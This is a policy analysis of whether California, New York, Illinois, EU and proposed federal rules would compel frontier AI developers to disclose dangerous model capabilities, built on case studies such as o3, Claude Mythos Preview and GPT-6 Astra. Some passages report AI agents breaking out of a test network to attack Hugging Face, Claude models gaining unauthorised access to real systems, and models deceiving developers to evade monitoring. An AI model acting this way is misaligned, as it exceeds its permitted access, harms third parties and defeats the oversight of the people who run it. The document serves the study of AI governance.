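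In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely written in 2023. The company was therefore changing its rules just as they became most important. A revision can make a policy stricter, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews that a model must now pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to customers.

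#### Anthropic, February 2026

Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its promise to pause, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. It also stopped defining fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it had found them too rigid.

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. If it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promised to match its competitors' protections if every competitor with a comparable model can make such a case.

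GovAI points out that Anthropic's old promise had always been weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

Anthropic took on new reporting duties in exchange for the weaker promise. It must state in regular Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports must also include a review of any decision since the last report to start using a riskier model internally. Anthropic promised to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models add more risk.

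These duties address two of the problems economists identified. Outsiders know that a report is due every three to six months, so if Anthropic stays silent, they won't assume it has nothing to report. And since declaring that a model has crossed a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to a pause, it has less to lose by being honest.

The declaration may achieve less than a pause. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a convincing sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk but carries on is unlikely to have the same effect. GovAI was concerned about the loss of the promise to pause, but on balance it preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. It also noted that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

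The new version also removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. According to GovAI, Anthropic did not explain why. Six weeks later, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Even the new reporting duties soon changed. In February, Anthropic's 30-day rule on risky internal models covered all of the policy's thresholds, including those for biological weapons. By July, Anthropic had limited the rule to misalignment and automated research. It probably made the change in May, when it recorded that it had "refined" its approach to updates between reports.

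Anthropic has promised to publish revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but nobody outside the company can stop it from making them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but concludes that "the central principle is trust".

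## What do existing laws require, and would they have compelled these announcements?

The laws in force by December 2026 would have compelled few of the early announcements. California requires large developers to publish their risk findings by the day they let outsiders use a model, and the European Union's rules call for a private report before a model goes on sale. Neither requires a developer to tell the public when it first finds a dangerous capability. The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic gave the model to other companies the same day, and California's law probably treats that as deployment.

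### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, so it covered Mythos Preview and Astra but none of the announcements from 2024 and 2025.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025, full text in AGORA) applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the important duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

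A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer can limit the report to basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

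The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading human control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a person closely directs the model seems to fall outside this definition.

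The most important term for early announcements is "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore use a model in-house for a year, and have outside testers examine it, without publishing a report.

### Reports that the public doesn't see

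Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Lawmakers removed that provision to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

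The legislature justified the secrecy by finding that such reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model escaped its monitors, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a model has reached a threshold, which is all that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to disclose.

Even OES may not hear about every important finding, because the duty covers only risk "resulting from internal use". If tests show that an unreleased model could teach a novice to make a pathogen, most of the danger would come from the model's release or theft, so a developer could plausibly leave that finding out of its summary.

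SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. An alarming test result alone is not an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

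It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was a reportable incident. No one is known to have been hurt, so it would have to qualify as the fourth kind. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to make them deceive the company, but lawyers could dispute whether breaking out of a test network counts as deception. If the rule applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Outsiders can't request a copy of any report it filed with OES.

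Employees could also reveal a finding. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list journalists, so the employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 may have had no protection under it, even if their concerns were justified.

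### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines deployment as California's law does and requires the same public report at deployment and similar confidential summaries about internal use.

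New York is stricter about incidents. A developer must report one within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that it has happened, so a company gains less by delaying a formal conclusion. The state's Department of Financial Services must also agree to any reporting schedule other than every three months, and it can write further regulations without new legislation. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

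Illinois adopted the same basic model in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor until 2028. It sets no separate start date for transparency reports, but the risk summaries in those reports depend on the framework, so developers may not have to publish complete reports before 2028.

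Illinois's law differs mainly in requiring an annual audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of its published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

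An audit could reveal that a developer crossed a threshold and then ignored its own rules. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, so a developer would pass even if it withheld a finding it had no duty to disclose. An annual audit would also be too slow to give warning of a model that goes on sale within weeks.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*).

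This is the earliest deadline in any of these laws, since a developer may know well before training ends that a model will qualify. But officials learn from the notice only that the model belongs to a class of powerful models, which may include most of the developer's recent models. The notice doesn't show whether this particular model can help someone make a virus or attack a power grid.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act in other ways. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report before it places a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report covers the model, the developer's assessment of its risks and the steps taken to reduce them. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes testing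 as continuing throughout a model's life, so a signatory should have some of the evidence for the report long before it is due.

Developers file these documents through the European Commission's confidential platform. The code calls for developers to publish summaries where the public needs them to assess or reduce a systemic risk, but the report itself goes to officials. Delaying a model's European launch also delays the report, and a model that never goes on the market may not need one.

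According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its power to demand information or recall a model began on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI's notice about Astra.

### Federal policy and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, Trump said the companies had agreed to "self-police" their work. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It came after all the main announcements discussed here, and its terms would not have compelled any of them.

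Congress does not appear to have passed a comparable law in the following two months. In late November, Senator Schatz was still objecting to colleagues who wanted to postpone the matter until the next year.

The administration has put more effort into limiting state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. But federal law can override SB 53, so Congress could remove the main public reporting duty without replacing it.

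### Would the laws have compelled the announcements?

The table below is based on the assumption that each law was fully in force at the time and that every model and company was large enough to be covered. The three state laws share a column because their public reports are due on the same day. In every case that involves a specific model, the developer would also have had to notify the European Commission privately within two weeks of knowing that the model qualified as a systemic risk.

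| Announcement | California, New York and Illinois | EU Act and code | Compelled when it came? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3's scores, 20 December 2024 | Nothing until customers got a version of o3 on 2 February 2025, then a public risk report | Private report to the AI Office before European release | No |
| Claude Opus 4's designation, 22 May 2025 | Public risk report due that day | Private report before European release | Yes, in substance |
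| OpenAI's biology forecast, 18 June 2025 | Nothing until the release of ChatGPT agent on 17 July, then a public risk report | Private report on ChatGPT agent before European release | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Public risk report probably due that day, when Glasswing members got access | Private report before any supply to the European market | Probably, in part |
| Astra's possible Critical rating, 7 August 2026 | Public risk report due on 3 September; private summary of any internal-use assessment, normally within three months | Private report before European release | No |

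No law would have required OpenAI to publish o3's scores in December 2024, because puzzle and mathematics results are not assessments of catastrophic risk. But the state laws would have required OpenAI to publish the system card for deep research, a later tool that ran on an early version of o3, at launch instead of 23 days afterward.

The same rule would have applied to the other late reports of 2025. To avoid it, Google would have had to argue that it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly to evaluate the model. Calling the model experimental would not have been enough. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but under the rule that would have depended on how much computing power the company had used to train it. State law is therefore a good remedy for late safety reports, though it does little to get companies to announce findings before release.

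For Claude Opus 4, a summary of the risk assessment would have had to include the result that Anthropic could not rule out the danger. Anthropic published this result on release day anyway. It could still have kept private its earlier decision to put stronger safeguards on its next leading model.

Mythos Preview is the hardest case, and SB 53 was in force at the time. Anthropic was not selling the model to the general public, but Glasswing members used it to find flaws in their own software. That looks like third-party use, and its main purpose was not to evaluate the model. If so, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by 7 April, and its long system card was at least partly legally required.

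The report might have been due earlier. A small group of customers already had the model when Fortune reported the leak on 26 March. If they were evaluating it for Anthropic, no report was due yet, but if they were mainly using it for their own work, Anthropic may have been late. Illinois will also exempt access that is mainly for "researching" a model, which could give companies another argument that a limited programme is not deployment.

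Anthropic could legally have kept Mythos Preview in-house and published nothing. The law probably required a risk report once Anthropic had decided to share the model, but it did not require Anthropic to publish exploit counts or the terms of Glasswing.

On this analysis, OpenAI's first notice about Astra was voluntary. The company could have said nothing until the release began on 3 September without breaching SB 53's reporting rules, and the public would then have lost all 27 days of warning. OES might have received a summary before the release, but only if OpenAI had assessed the risk of using Astra internally and its next report had been due by then.

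Existing laws would not have required a public report on the models the public knows least about: GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved; the unnamed model in the Hugging Face attack; and, for as long as they stay inside the companies, the models behind the October mathematics papers and the Riemann proof.

### When a company's promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 may also require some announcements indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, a company that broke a promise in its framework risked only its reputation. Now, if the framework promises an announcement, the company may have a legal duty to make it.

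Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a rule on risky internal models with a 30-day deadline. SB 53 contains no such deadline, but if the policy counts as Anthropic's framework under the law, California could penalise the company for missing it. In that case, an announcement under the rule would not be wholly voluntary, even though Anthropic wrote the rule.

This does not make the Astra notice a legal duty, because OpenAI had promised to publish test results only for major deployments. But its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI had suspected that Astra was Critical and carried on as before, it might have risked breaking the law as well as its own policy. Declaring the uncertainty and pausing the work that fell short of its new security requirements helped OpenAI show that it was following its rules,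 so the law may have encouraged the announcement.

The ban on misleading statements has a similar effect. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI could have kept quiet in August, but telling reporters that Astra was late for some other reason and posed no unusual danger would have risked breaking the law. Companies may usually stay silent, so the ban matters most when they are already facing questions.

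An enforceable framework can achieve only so much. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stresses that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company must explain how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the thresholds. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less, because each additional promise is another it can be penalised for breaking.

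It can also be unclear which of a company's documents the law makes binding. OpenAI wrote its newer Frontier Governance Framework with the California and EU rules in mind, but it also kept its older Preparedness Framework. If only the newer document counts, any promises that appear only in the older one remain voluntary. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition too, so a court may eventually have to decide whether the law covers it.

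### Enforcement so far

There was little evidence by December 2026 of how well these laws worked. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have published system cards since then, but most of them already did so before the law, which makes this weak evidence that the law changed their behaviour.

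The most important legal action came on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta accused the company of misleading the public and of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the case may reveal little about how courts will read SB 53. It does show that a state can use older, general laws against a company for what it does with a model before release.

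The lawsuit could make companies more careful about what they tell the public, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people. It could also make them less open, especially if the technical report that OpenAI voluntarily published in August helps the state to win. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's mistakes comes from that report.

The penalties in SB 53 are unlikely to deter the largest developers by themselves. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, while OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidies for users of its defensive tools. A lawsuit can harm a developer much more than the penalty does, through bad publicity and lost management time, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Safety staff protected by the law can bring their own cases if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

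Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The public may learn how many incidents companies reported without learning which companies or models were involved.

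## What would a mandatory rule add, and what could it cost?

A mandatory rule could require every large developer to report dangerous findings by a fixed date, including findings about models it never releases. It could also give companies reasons to test less, or to delay uncertain warnings until their lawyers approve them. Both effects depend heavily on the trigger, the event that starts the developer's duty to report. The main public duties now in force start at release, but researchers and some members of Congress have proposed earlier triggers.

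### What announcements leave out

Voluntary announcements cover only the developers that choose to make them, so far mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. California's legislature gave uneven reporting as a reason for SB 53. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, reproduces the legislature's finding that not all developers provided "consistent and sufficient" reporting. A rule could close this gap among American companies, but it would have little power over a developer that operates only in China.

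A rule could also set a deadline. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. That was 30 days before Fortune reported the leak and 42 days before Anthropic's own announcement. Anthropic may not have known on the first day how well the model could hack, but it has never had to say when it found out.

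A common format would make reports easier to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, use different measures of how much AI research their models do. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models. But a shared format is not enough if developers run different tests. When OpenAI called for comparable transparency reports, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that these and other parts of the company's plan relied on unstated prerequisites.

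Penalties for false statements would probably add less, since a law can deter lies more easily than honest mistakes. METR and Redwood Research were able to correct OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack because they had read the agents' transcripts. A rule that gave outside investigators access to transcripts might lead to more corrections than a fine would.

### Proposals that start at release

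Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law that would apply only to the largest developers, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Each developer would publish its safety framework, certify its compliance with it, and publish a system card when it deployed a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic argued that a law would stop companies from later withdrawing disclosures they were making voluntarily.

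Much like SB 53, such a law would have caught late safety reports but produced no warning before release. It would have required frameworks to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misaligned AI, but would not have required them to cover hacking, the subject of the two most important early warnings of 2026.

By October 2026 Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk, including through a cyberattack, of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that developers would have to test their models, publish reports on new ones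 and admit outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

An evaluator could therefore warn only officials before release. OpenAI's August finding on Astra probably would not have qualified, because being unable to rule out a capability is far from showing that harm is imminent.

### Proposals for models in internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that developers should answer about models doing sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The questions also cover models that customers can use, because the internal risks are much the same.

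| Subject | Example of a question | Expected benefit | Main risk of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the model's abilities differ from those of public models? | Outsiders notice sudden jumps | Rivals learn of a new model and speed up their own work |
| Usage | How long does the model work without human direction? | Outsiders can judge how much harm an accident could do | The company reveals its methods or attracts criticism |
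| Safety measures | Has the company tested whether the model can fool its monitors? | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Who can use the model, and for what? | Outsiders can judge the risk from insiders | The company avoids looking for faults it would have to disclose |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Under their proposal, a developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. One of the four questions they would ask first is how internal models differ from public ones, and an honest answer would provide most of what Ball and Kokotajlo wanted.

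They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, so a developer could understate a danger. They believe companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic for a model that never leaves the company. Outside access would help more. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

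Delaney and colleagues describe in more detail how a report should argue its case. A developer would report on an internal model that posed more risk than any it had released, perhaps because the model was more capable or lacked the usual safeguards. It would have to explain why using the model was acceptably safe, considering whether the model, or an employee misusing it, had the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. If a change undermined this argument, the developer would have 14 days to send regulators an update, and it would also report quarterly to catch gradual changes.

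The public would get a redacted summary. Details of how the company guards against its own staff would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since publishing them could help a dishonest employee evade those safeguards.

### Proposals that start with a discovery

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues, including a researcher from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a reporting system that could work with or without a law. In the voluntary version, developers might pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they reported in good faith. In a mandatory version, regulators could punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, while a "safe harbor" would protect developers from liability arising from their reports. Damaging information could also be shared without naming the developer.

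Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. The bill comes closer to setting an ordinary deadline. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that developers would have seven days from discovery to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Commerce would then have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate violation.

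The bill would keep the reports from the public, so it would meet only half of Ball and Kokotajlo's aim. Commerce would also have to decide, after consulting developers and other experts, what makes a capability dangerous enough to report. Whether the bill would have covered Astra in August depends on that decision.

### What would OpenAI's September proposal require?

On 9 September 2026, six days after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Its head of global affairs wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI wanted Congress to require testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. It did not ask Congress to make companies tell the public when an unreleased model turns out to have a dangerous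 ability.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but OpenAI set no date for publication, so the public might not see them until release day. Separate assessments would cover powerful models in internal use, but those results would go to CAISI.

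OpenAI widened one proposed duty between June and September. In June it wanted companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models", a phrase that might have excluded the unreleased model behind the July attack on Hugging Face. In September Lehane also called for a duty to notify any organisation whose security a model had broken through during development or testing, if the model gained material access to protected systems or confidential information.

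That duty would be most useful to a victim that had not noticed a break-in. Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so a notice would mainly have told it who was responsible. The duty would probably also have applied to Anthropic, which reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It would not have applied to Astra in August, because OpenAI had found an ability but no victim.

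In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". By August 2026, it was asking California to add rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who suggested that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the reason. A company that already publishes a lot may gain from a law that makes its competitors do the same. OpenAI's proposals could still be sound, but this possible motive is a reason to read them carefully.

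### Do developers already say enough?

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to CNA. Mollenkamp reported that one order in 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* says the administration has rejected calls for more oversight. A duty to report differs from the calls to slow AI down that Trump has dismissed as "negative forces", since a developer could report a finding and continue at full speed.

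Some members of the president's party want to go further. In September 2026, Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford and Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz proposed a transparency bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it.

The Astra notice is the best evidence for leaving disclosure to companies. OpenAI published it one day after reaching its conclusion, while Moran's bill would allow seven days to report to Commerce. Other cases are evidence against leaving it to them. OpenAI published the biological warning in the deep research system card 23 days after releasing the product, and the public heard of one model only because it had helped to attack another company. We cannot tell from these cases which kind of behaviour is typical.

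### Would companies stop looking?

If only a finding triggers the duty to report, a developer can avoid that duty by not running the test. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, raise a similar worry about governance, that companies required to publish their faults may examine themselves less closely.

For example, a competitor with a model as capable as Claude Opus 4 might have had nothing to report if it had not run an uplift trial. The more careful company would have had the extra duty and the bad publicity.

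Companies could also write their thresholds so that few findings count. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, so a rule based on companies' own thresholds would probably have missed the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. Such a rule gives companies a reason to drop thresholds, though there is no evidence that Anthropic left out cyberattacks to avoid disclosure.

Lawmakers could deal with this by making testing compulsory, as Anthropic and OpenAI both propose. They could also let a government body set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, would require a new Commerce official to write such standards within 180 days, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

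The most direct remedy is to also require a report when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving the question open. Anthropic already applied this principle to safeguards when it put Opus 4 under ASL-3.

The cases don't show whether companies would test less under a mandatory rule. None of these developers has yet had a legal duty to announce findings before release, so none has had that reason to avoid making them.

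### Would official forms replace early warnings?

Anthropic warned in 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods of testing AI go out of date within months. A rigid rule could especially harm early warnings. If the law had required complete test results, OpenAI could not have included them in its first notice about Astra because it was still running the tests.

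A deadline might also slow the fastest companies. A developer that would have announced a finding after one day might take all seven days if its lawyers wanted time to check every sentence, especially with California suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public.

A rule can avoid much of this by requiring a brief notice first and the evidence later. PolicyRisk notes that under Moran's bill, developers would send updates as they learned more. OpenAI released its information on Astra in a similar order. Delaney and colleagues would also require developers to state their uncertainty, give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence.

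Legal protection could make companies more candid, but lawmakers would have to limit it. Under the safe harbor that Kolt and colleagues suggest, a company might worry less that an honest report would be used against it in court. If the protection also covered the reported conduct, a company could escape responsibility for that conduct by reporting it. OpenAI opposes blanket safe harbors and wants companies to remain accountable for severe harm.

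A little evidence suggests that developers can be candid while under legal duties. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI published Astra's system card, which included unfavourable results from outside testers. But one document under a new law cannot settle the question, and OpenAI had often published unfavourable results before the law existed.

### What would compliance cost?

In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that conflicting state laws would divert money and staff from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. The administration raised a similar concern in its December 2025 order against state AI laws.

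Size limits like the one in SB 53 address most of the concern about small companies. Large developers can reuse existing work because California accepts a suitable system card (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The cost of reporting on internal models is less certain. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to come from setting up the system, but they did not estimate the amount.

Overlapping rules create some extra work. OpenAI, for example, published a second framework in response to SB 53, according to CIO Dive. None of the cases shows how much such work costs. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays" in 2026, but those came from new security measures, not from disclosure.

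A federal rule could also remove some protection the public already has. OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's draft bill would both override some state laws, and Mollenkamp reported that a House discussion draft from June 2026 would do so for three years. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a weaker duty, companies would have one rule to follow, but the public might learn less than it does now.

### Would disclosure help competitors or attackers?

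Charnock and colleagues warn that a report showing a large shift of computing power to internal research could push competitors to do the same. The o3 preview and Project Glasswing may both have spurred competitors, but those companies were already investing heavily, so it's hard to say how much either announcement changed their plans.

A mandatory rule may harm a company's competitive position less than a voluntary announcement does, because the company's rivals have to disclose too. When Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, he gave competitors information without their having to publish their own.

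The risk that an announcement will help attackers depends mainly on how much detail it gives. Hackers could learn from OpenAI's August notice that a powerful model existed, but not how to break into a computer. The notice may have made Astra a more attractive target for thieves, which is a reason to secure a model before announcing it and perhaps to allow a few days' delay. Instructions for evading a company's monitors are much more dangerous, and almost every proposal would let developers withhold them from the public. No known case shows an attacker using a developer's announcement in this way.

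### Three triggers compared

We can compare the triggers on equal terms by assuming that each requires a short public notice. The first would require it on the day of release. The second would allow seven days, as in Moran's bill, after a developer concluded that a model had crossed one of the developer's own thresholds or that it could not rule this out. The third would allow 14 days, as in the standard by Delaney and colleagues, after a company began using a substantially more capable model internally. Under both proposals, the reports would go to officials, so a public notice goes further than either.

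| Case | Notice due at release | Notice due after a threshold finding | Notice due after internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 February 2025, with deep research | Probably none | Date unknown, possibly before the December 2024 preview |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Possibly earlier, since Anthropic has not said when it reached its conclusion | Date unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, if partners' access counts as release | Probably none for hacking | 10 March 2026 |
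| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 13 August 2026 | Date unknown |
| Unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack | Never | Unknown, since OpenAI published no rating | Possibly before the attack |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never | Unknown | Probably before the press report of 28 September 2026 |

A rule triggered by release would be the easiest to enforce, because everyone can see when a product goes on sale, but it would give the public no time to prepare and would not cover the last two models.

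The threshold trigger would produce the most useful notices, since the public would learn which danger the developer had found. It would also produce few of them. For Astra, it would have guaranteed 21 days of warning even if OpenAI had preferred to say nothing. But it depends on the company's own tests and thresholds, so it would probably have missed what Mythos Preview could do to other people's software. Lawmakers could fix that by writing a common list of dangers.

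Under a rule triggered by internal deployment, the public would have received its first official notice of Mythos Preview 16 days before the leak and 28 days before Anthropic's announcement. Internal deployment is also the only one of the three triggers likely to cover the model behind the Riemann proof, because mathematical ability does not cross any threshold. However, an early notice might contain little information, because two weeks after staff start using a model, the developer may know that it is better than the last one but not what it can do to a bank or a power grid.

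Outsiders would also have trouble enforcing this trigger. Companies change their internal models continually, and each would have to decide which changes were substantial and when testing had become use. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet deployed the model. Delaney and colleagues would partly solve this problem by including models with reduced safeguards, but a regulator would still need audits or whistleblowers to discover unreported models.

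A law could combine the triggers by requiring confidential reports when internal use begins, a brief public notice when a developer finds or cannot rule out a listed danger, and a full report at release. That would cover more of these cases than any single trigger and keep most of the sensitive detail private. But like the existing laws, it would not have required OpenAI to publish o3's scores in December 2024.
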